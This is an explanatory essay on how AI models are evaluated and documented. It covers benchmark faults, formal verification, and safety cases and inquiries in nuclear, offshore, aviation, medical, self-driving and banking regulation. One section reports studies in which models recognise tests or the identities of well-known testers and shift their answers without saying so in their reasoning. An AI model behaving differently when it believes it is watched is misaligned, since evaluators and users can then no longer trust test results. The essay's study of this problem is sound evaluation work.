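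Vladimirova and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "Fairness Card" stating their prompts, settings, scoring method and treatment of refusals, which many audits leave out. Nobody can interpret a score without knowing how the evaluator obtained it, which is a good argument for treating the document as part of the product. But a buyer would learn nothing about stories from a card that accurately describes a test on memos, so someone would have to test stories separately.

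A new version of a test can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter grading to a test of whether AI-written code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and finished behind three models it had beaten before. A buyer who used the old scores to choose between SWE-2 and one of those three might have chosen differently a few months later, although none of the models had changed.

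### Faults in the tests

Even a fully described test can be flawed. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks drawn from real open-source projects, with automatic checks for each solution. It was a corrected version of an earlier benchmark that included some impossible tasks, and developers routinely quoted their scores on the new version when they launched models. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it. Some of the checks rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the tasks in training. The first flaw lowers scores and the second raises them, so nobody can tell whether an old score is too high or too low.

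OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. If no correct solution could pass those tasks, a flawless model would score about 70%.

OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. For example, a faulty check that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is. This slightly hurts a company advertising the model, but helps a company arguing that the model is too weak to help an attacker. In the invented cyber case, the model first solved 6 of 60 practice tasks. If 18 of those tasks had been unsolvable, the company would have had a smaller safety margin than it thought, unless it had compared the model with apprentices who attempted the same tasks. Such a comparison protects against some faults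 that a fixed pass mark would not.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, the hidden requirements built into the checks, tests for leakage into training data, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This would let buyers discount an unreliable score, but it would not repair the benchmark. Auditors also need to see the tasks, and published tasks tend to end up in training data. Keeping the tasks private reduces this leakage, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

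### Models that recognise a tester or a test

Even if the tasks are sound and have not leaked, the model may behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment on this through Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. They gave Anthropic's Claude 280 user identities, each consisting of an e-mail address and a short memory file like one a coding assistant might have. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, people with ordinary names and the same employers as the first group, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public.

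Each task paired every user identity with the same set of about 100 items. Claude had to say how confident it was that it would stick to a decision in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity was not directly relevant to any of these tasks.

The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. It refused borderline requests about as often as it did for other users. People with ordinary names at the same employers produced weaker shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name has some effect by itself.

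Some individuals produced much larger shifts. Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. That result was nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also 7 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion under Askell's identity, and 14 points more likely under that of the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are not evidence about the people named. When they tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

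Evaluators often use made-up names and companies in their tests, so they may miss behaviour that only real ones bring out. People who test models professionally are also among those whom models are most likely to treat differently. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities tested, but eight of the ten with the largest shifts in model behaviour. A test protocol should therefore record which identity the model could see, and a careful evaluator would repeat some tests with other identities.

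This evidence does not justify dismissing published scores. Most of the shifts are too small to change a verdict, and the experiment mainly measured responses to fixed prompts, such as stated confidence, rather than performance on critical work. In pilot tests, the researchers found no effect on some more clear-cut tasks, including one in which Claude judged whether other models had cheated. The lack of visible signs of the effect is more worrying. In the runs with Askell's identity, the older model GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its written reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, though their answers still shifted. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

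A model's ability to recognise the test itself is potentially more serious. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets by Apollo Research, a safety lab, and the MATS research programme. Leading models could tell tests from real use almost as well as people could, although they tended to overestimate how likely a test was. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Some tests that insert text into a model's response to see how it continues have a similar weakness. In experiments that AISI describes, Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected inserted text that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, and models often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning the insertion.

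No number of trials can make up for a model behaving differently when it is tested. If a model detects every test and behaves perfectly in all of them, but fails 1% of the time in real use, then after three million clean trials the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.0001% on its failure rate, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objected that sampling real interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, because sampling real use removes the difference between test and use, but only after users have borne the risk.

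### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal verification does not depend on sampling. Engineers state a property of a program in mathematical language, somebody writes a proof that the program has it, and a small, verified program called a proof checker goes through every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes the proof and makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Unlike a model card, the proof is itself the evidence, because a sceptic can run the checker on it without knowing who wrote it or how honest they were.

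Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted each test into a formal statement about every possible input below 64 MB, which Claude then proved. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for people to read, but a proof checker can verify them instead.

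People need to read the statements that Claude proved, because "Claude verified 123 libraries" suggests a much broader scope than EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes.

| | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The parts of the libraries that 239 single-threaded test programs run | Functions that those programs never call, and use by several threads at once |
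| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check | Whether the output is right |
| Inputs | Every input below 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Machine | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Code compiled for other processors, and any way in which real machines differ from the model |
| Version | The code that Claude proved, in some cases after patching it | Unpatched copies already in use |

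An image library that returned a blank picture for every photograph could satisfy such a proof. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published end-to-end proof of a complete x86 program of a common Linux type. The choice of processor matters because x86 chips are much more common than RISC-V chips and harder to model. Both projects worked on compiled code, so their users do not have to trust the compiler that produced it.

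Bugs can remain in code just outside what a proof covers. An engineer writing on kirancodes.me fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program depends. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results: in 105 million runs the application code had no memory errors, and both of the bugs found were in code that the proofs did not cover. This is strong evidence for the proof, but it also shows that the word "verified" can mislead. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the word to mean many different things.

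Announcements can also be broader than the proofs behind them. In October 2025 the company Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" in its system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Gunton later examined the work and found that it established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. He also described its known limitations and some further gaps discovered only recently. The proof checker had worked correctly, but it cannot compare a theorem with a press release, so a person who understands both must do that.

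Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under what assumptions. Engineers can at least write down what a compression library should do, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "serious help with a cyberattack" that a checker could apply to everything a language model might write. Developers therefore still have to test the model's own behaviour, although they could prove useful things about the software around it, such as the code that keeps it off the network.

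## What other regulated industries require

For decades, regulators have had to decide whether to allow reactors, airliners and oil platforms, even though testing alone cannot prove them safe. In each of these industries, the maker or operator writes a large document. The industries differ in what else they require before the product goes into use, and in who can refuse permission.

| Industry | Main document and its author | What must exist besides it | Who decides |
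|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (UK) | Safety case, by the operator | A licensed site, and a finished plant that has passed its tests | The nuclear regulator |
| Offshore oil (UK) | Safety case, by the operator | Independent checks of safety-critical equipment | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) |
| Aviation software | Plans, records and a final summary, by the developer | Tests linked to every requirement, and an aircraft that passes its own tests | The aviation authority |
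| Medical devices (US) | Marketing submission, by the manufacturer | Evidence of performance, often without a trial on patients | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Self-driving cars (US) | Safety case, usually voluntary | Permits in some states, and crash reports after launch | Mostly the company |
| Bank models (US) | Model documentation, by the model's developers | A review by people who did not build the model | The bank, with government examiners looking on |

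### Nuclear power and offshore oil

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to 1965, when Britain introduced them for nuclear power. The company that runs the plant writes the case and needs the regulator's permission at set points, such as before it restarts a reactor after a major maintenance shutdown. By then the regulator also expects test results from the actual plant and a trained crew. Inspectors visit throughout the plant's life, and the regulator can keep a reactor shut even if the written argument is good.

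The offshore oil industry adopted the safety case after 167 people died in the disaster at Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the night crew started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve, although a permit recorded the removal. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fire burst pipelines that carried more gas from neighbouring platforms.

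According to Hansard (1990), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Department of Energy had inspected the Piper Alpha platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of Occidental. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought this system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. His criticism supports the use of documents, because an inspector who can see a corroded pipe will still struggle to judge how one shift hands over to the next unless the company has set out how the handover is supposed to happen.

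Cullen's 106 recommendations included requiring the operator to write a safety case for each installation and the regulator to keep reviewing it. Another principal recommendation was a single offshore safety regulator with its own specialist inspectors (Barrell, 1992). The government gave the job to HSE, which, unlike the Department of Energy, had no duty to promote oil production. *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994) explains that the 1992 regulations would make it an offence to run an installation without an accepted safety case after November 1995.

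Checks continue after HSE accepts the safety case. The operator must list the equipment that the safety argument depends on and have an independent, competent person examine it. HSE's inspectors also go offshore to compare the case with the platform. If the case relies on fire pumps that start within seconds of an alarm, an inspector can ask the crew to start them. An inspector who finds a serious danger can order the work to stop.

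The documents' effect on safety is harder to determine, because companies had already changed a lot of hardware before the 1992 regulations. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* quotes an industry representative's report from November 1991 that companies had checked 400 emergency shutdown valves and moved 150 of them. They had also installed 57 systems for cutting off gas at the seabed; the whole North Sea had previously had ten. Some of this work followed from a 1989 government rule about pipeline valves, but operators used safety assessments to decide where they needed seabed systems.

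No accident on a British installation has killed nearly as many people since, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If disasters of that size would otherwise happen about once every 25 years, the chance of none in the 34 years since 1992 would be e^(−34/25), or about 26%, even if the regulations had no effect. HSE (1995) published an interim evaluation drawing on five studies, but the regime came fully into force only that year, so it was much too early to count the disasters it had prevented.

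Later inspections showed that installations with accepted safety cases could still be poorly maintained. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE visited nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted case to operate, and found widespread weaknesses in how companies maintained safety-critical equipment. Feakins and colleagues cite Tim Kelly's 2008 complaint about "safety case shelf-ware", meaning documents that nobody uses once they have served their purpose. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants in Aberdeen, raised similar doubts in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018) and asked how to make the offshore documents more relevant.

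Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes the American approach, by contrast, as prescriptive: the regulator writes detailed rules and the company follows them. The Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 led to calls for the United States to adopt something closer to the British system. But one disaster under each approach is weak evidence for preferring either, and the British reform changed the regulator and the equipment as well as the paperwork.

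### Aviation software

Aviation authorities ask for something closer to a long checklist. Developers usually satisfy them that an aircraft's software is fit for use by following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The developer first works out what would happen if the software failed. The worse the consequences, the more objectives the developer must meet, and the more of them need checking by someone other than the person who did the work.

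| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition must affect a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision must go both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

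Suppose the software allows an engine's thrust reverser to open if the pilot has pulled a lever and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. One test in which the reverser opens may run every statement, and a second in which it stays shut makes the decision go both ways. If the wheels are loaded and spinning in the first test, a program with "and" typed instead of "or" could pass both. Level A would expose the mistake because it requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests. In one of them the wheels carry weight but do not spin, and the faulty program keeps the reverser shut when it should open.

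Developers have to derive their tests from the requirements, and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. They must also keep records that trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. This tracing reveals code that may do something nobody asked for, and requirements that nobody has tested.

The authority, or a specialist it has delegated the work to, typically reviews a project at four stages, from the plans to the final evidence. A reviewer can pick one requirement and ask to see the code, the test, the result, and the name of the person who checked them. The documents therefore serve as an index to work that must exist elsewhere. Approval also covers the system or aircraft that runs the software, and the aircraft must pass its own ground and flight tests.

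All of this is evidence of how carefully people built the software, but it does not measure how often the software will fail. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to any level, because no test could run long enough to confirm the rate that the most critical systems need. If a team met all 71 objectives, there is good reason to expect fewer faults, since the team had many chances to find them, but no one can convert that count into a probability of failure. The process also offers less protection against a wrong requirement, because code can implement one perfectly, as later happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

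Airliners have an excellent safety record, which defenders of DO-178C can cite in its favor. Backup systems, pilots and decades of accident investigation also contributed to that record, so nobody can say how much of it is due to the standard.

Little of the method would transfer directly to a language model. A developer can trace the code that runs the model, but can't trace a behaviour to particular numbers among the billions that training produced. Code coverage would be almost meaningless, because most models run nearly all of that code for a single question, whatever the answer. The parts that would transfer are organisational, such as the independent checks and the reviewer's right to choose what to examine.

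### AI-enabled medical devices

Medicine has the most direct evidence on approval documents for AI, because the FDA has authorised hundreds of devices that use AI and keeps public records of problems with them. Nearly all reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to run a new trial on patients. The earlier device does not have to use AI, as long as the two devices have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.

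In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA recommends that a submission include a file of the risks and how the manufacturer controls them, and a description of the model detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent. It also asks for validation results with confidence intervals, broken down by groups such as age and sex and by the equipment that collected the data. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the validation data should come from different sites than the training data, and the manufacturer should fix its statistical plan in advance.

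FDA also asks manufacturers how the version they tested differs from the version they will sell. Otherwise a company could keep adjusting a model until it passed, or validate one model and ship another. The agency treats a model card as a helpful but optional way to present information to users, and it gives far more space to validation.

The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. It is also still a draft, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency has already issued final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under that guidance, a manufacturer can agree on a plan for future changes with the agency and then make those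 changes without a new submission each time. The agency's work on generative AI is at an earlier stage, and in August it published a discussion paper asking how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

Three studies have looked at what happened to devices after FDA let them onto the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the agency's recall database. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 events. Manufacturers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices.

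After adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more faults are found. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

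Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The raw figures look much like the earlier result:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrank a lot after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Missing information raised the rate of recall by an estimated 39%, but the 95% interval ran from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. They still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors, because their threshold was an 80% probability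 that a feature raises the risk, which is low for a conclusion about causes.

Recall rates differed more between products with and without hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so it may explain part of their odds ratio. The two studies also draw on much the same FDA list, so the second is weaker independent confirmation than it appears.

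*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Manufacturers attributed half of them to the design of the software or the device. Software causes of all kinds accounted for 46% of the recalls, compared with 9% across all 510(k) devices. That fits the view that more testing before launch would have helped, although manufacturers supplied the causes themselves and were still investigating 23% of the recalls.

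Both Lee's and Ren's teams relied on public records, so neither could distinguish a company that ran no validation study from one that ran a good study and didn't report it. The devices in Ren's "missing" row had almost the same recall rate as those with no study. If the pattern is real, a buyer has some reason to treat a public summary that doesn't mention validation as a bad sign, but adding the missing information would not necessarily make a device safer.

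A recall is also an imperfect sign of harm, because some recalls fix a fault before it hurts anyone, and a company can correct software with an update that it never labels a recall. Still, researchers can study these questions only because manufacturers must report problems after approval, in records that outsiders can search.

### Self-driving cars

For cars, safety cases and on-road results are both well developed. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, calls for the maker of an autonomous vehicle to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case's writer must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no minimum number of test miles.

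The standard also calls for measurements that could show that a claim in the case has become false. For example, a company that claims its car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop could count how often the car brakes later than it should. It could treat too high a count as a failure of the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. The cars' daily driving then tests the claims in the document.

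UL 4600 is voluntary. No federal official approves a self-driving system before it goes on the road, though some states, such as California, require permits. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes, and it can investigate the crashes and order recalls.

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, uses its own safety case to decide whether its system is ready, and publishes crash rates as a check after deployment. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates, regardless of who was at fault, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

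| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row comes from about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance could have affected such a small count, but even at the top of its 95% interval, just under nine crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 15% of the human one. The result has also been stable as the mileage grew. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes and the same 82% reduction in injury crashes.

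The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. This is roughly what one would expect, since a careful driver can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

Human crash records are incomplete, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for this, which makes its own cars compare better, but it doesn't adjust the rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. It also adjusts the human figures to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. These choices are reasonable, and other researchers can test them because Waymo publishes the identifiers of the federal crash reports it used.

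Smaller subsets of the data deserve more caution. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Deaths are even rarer. American drivers overall have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so one would expect only about three over the distance Waymo has driven in total. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would perform on a snowy mountain pass.

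Waymo still needs a safety case alongside its crash data, because the data arrive only after passengers and pedestrians have taken the risk, and they average across software versions. When Waymo wants to release a new version or open in a city with heavy snow, it has to argue that the old record still applies. It can make that argument in the safety case, and the next year's crash rate will show whether the argument was sound. An outsider who had to choose one of the two should still take the crash data, at least for cities where Waymo already drives.

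### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator issued SR 11-7, which is guidance on these models. The regulators expected banks to document each model in enough detail that someone unfamiliar with it could understand how it worked and where its limits were. They also expected each model to be validated by people who had not built it, had no stake in its approval, and had enough standing in the bank to make their objections count.

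Validation had three parts: checking whether the model's design made sense, monitoring whether it still worked as conditions changed, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, or about 200. If borrowers default independently, chance would rarely move that number by more than about 30. If 300 default, the bank cannot defend the model by pointing to its documentation. Validators still have to find out why, because many borrowers get into trouble together in a recession, and a sound model could miss by that much.

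Banks approved most models themselves. Government examiners then reviewed a selection and criticised what they found lacking. This criticism mattered to banks even though SR 11-7 was guidance, not law.

That pressure is now weaker. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal banking regulators, replaced SR 11-7. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance still covers independent challenge, monitoring and documentation. But RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, one of the three regulators, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

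The new guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and agents, though it covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI and agents. For now, banks have more detailed federal guidance on validating a conventional credit model than on validating an agent that writes to customers.

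### What AI shares with these industries

An AI system built into a scanner or a car is covered by the rules for scanners or cars. General-purpose models mostly fall outside such rules, and only some of the conditions that make documentation useful in older industries apply to their developers.

Other regulated industries differ from AI most in inspection. An inspector from Britain's Health and Safety Executive can board an offshore platform without the operator's consent, and bank examiners can ask for a model's records. Outsiders have mostly tested general-purpose AI models by agreement with the developer, who decides how much they see. Statutes such as the EU's AI Act have begun to change this. Inspection matters even for honest developers, because people write documentation more carefully when an outsider may arrive and check that the system works as described.

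AI is not as far behind on independent testing, partly because older industries often don't require an outside checker. In aviation and banking, the independent checker can work for the same company if they did not do the original work. AI developers can arrange that without a new law, as Anthropic did when it had a second team criticise its risk report. Government institutes and outside laboratories also test some models before release, but there is usually no rule that a bad result stops the launch.

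Incident reporting made the recall studies and Waymo's comparison possible. Some AI laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but nobody has a measure for chatbots comparable to crashes per million miles. There is no agreed equivalent of a crash, and no human benchmark for most of what people ask a model to do. Developers hold records of an enormous number of conversations, probably a richer source of data than any carmaker has, but outside researchers cannot search them as they can FDA's recall database. Privacy is a good reason not to publish them outright.

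Liability gives a company a reason to make its documents accurate. British nuclear operators must compensate people for radiation damage even without proof of negligence, and American device makers can be sued over defective products. AI developers can be sued too, but courts have yet to settle how product liability applies to text generated by a general-purpose model. Until they do, a developer may struggle to estimate how much a false claim in a model card would cost.

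## What accident inquiries found about safety documents

After a serious accident, investigators can compare what a company wrote about its product with what the product did. Their reports show in detail how an unsafe system can have complete paperwork.

### The Nimrod safety case

XV230 was a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, caught fire and exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Most likely, fuel overflowed through a valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay containing a pipe full of very hot air.

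The Nimrod had a safety case, which British regulations had required for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took about four years, cost several hundred thousand pounds, and ended in 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The table takes its comparison of the safety case with the real aircraft from the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the Review.

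| Subject | What the authors of the safety case wrote | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in the bay | A detection and suppression system reduces the danger | The bay had neither |
| The hot pipe | It is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use during flight, for extra air conditioning |
| The pipe's insulation | It keeps the surface cooler than the air inside | It had gaps, some sections had none, and some was in poor condition |
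| Leaks from fuel couplings | About one in a million flying hours | There were 30 a year in 1988, and by 2006 one a fortnight in operational aircraft |
| The overflow valve | No mention of the danger to the bay behind it | On earlier flights, fuel had left the valve and re-entered the fuselage further back |

Finding these errors required no new tests. A mechanic could have corrected the first by looking into the bay, and the maintenance records contradicted the leak rate. If the rate for a whole aircraft was one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would mean that the fleet flew 30 million hours a year, which would take more than 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. But the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

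Better tests of the parts might not have helped either, because the Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 malfunctioned. The danger came from a combination of design changes, which is the kind of danger a safety case is meant to find. The changes were made around 1969, 1979 and 1989, each by a different team or for a different purpose.

### Why the reviewers missed the fire hazard

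A careful reader of BAE's reports could have seen that the work was unfinished. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot pipe.

At the handover meetings in 2004, however, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and, in Haddon-Cave's judgement, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later dealt with the open hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

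Haddon-Cave traces much of this to everyone involved believing that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. By the rule of three, 30 years without such a fire is consistent with a yearly chance as high as one in ten. The record was also a poor guide to the risk in 2005, since the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the air force had begun to fly the aircraft much harder in the late 1990s. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

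The ministry had received a more accurate document years before, but nobody with authority acted on it. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's Review, describes a 1998 report in which a team that had examined the Nimrod fleet warned that the air force was trying to keep up its level of flying with far fewer people. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry then set its logistics organisation a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years and abolished the post of chief engineer of the air force. The leader of the Nimrod team told the Review that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him.

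### "Paper safety" and the proposed cure

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases had created "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous reports, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was right. Like Leveson, who worries about confirmation bias, he complained that the writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be dangerous. He had also seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams yards long, and warned that people find false comfort in complexity.

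He still supported safety cases and told the engineers that these were "invaluable tools in modern risk management". The Review recommended that the military keep them but write them in-house, make them much shorter, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. Each type of aircraft would have one case and one register of risks. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that the writers would think about managing risk rather than assume safety. Greenblatt proposed something similar for AI developers 16 years later.

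Haddon-Cave concluded that if BAE and the ministry had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and dealt with it, and XV230 would not have been lost. This is a strong endorsement of safety cases, but most of the benefit he describes would have come from examining the aircraft and changing it, which people could have done without the final report. The Military Aviation Authority likewise says that a safety case does not in itself reduce risk, and that people become safer only when somebody acts on the findings.

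The reform was only partly successful. The government created the new regulator, as the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records, but the regulator's manual still uses the term "safety case" and still defines it as an argument that the aircraft is safe. The Military Aviation Authority also found that military safety cases were too often just a store of evidence with no clear argument connecting it to the claim of safety. Some of the "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper" that Haddon-Cave had objected to evidently remained.

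### The Boeing 737 MAX

BAE and the ministry did their work on the Nimrod carelessly. By contrast, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX in 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

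Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation, a tight turn at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and gave it much more power to lower the nose. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news service, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA about these changes. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about them, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots would need.

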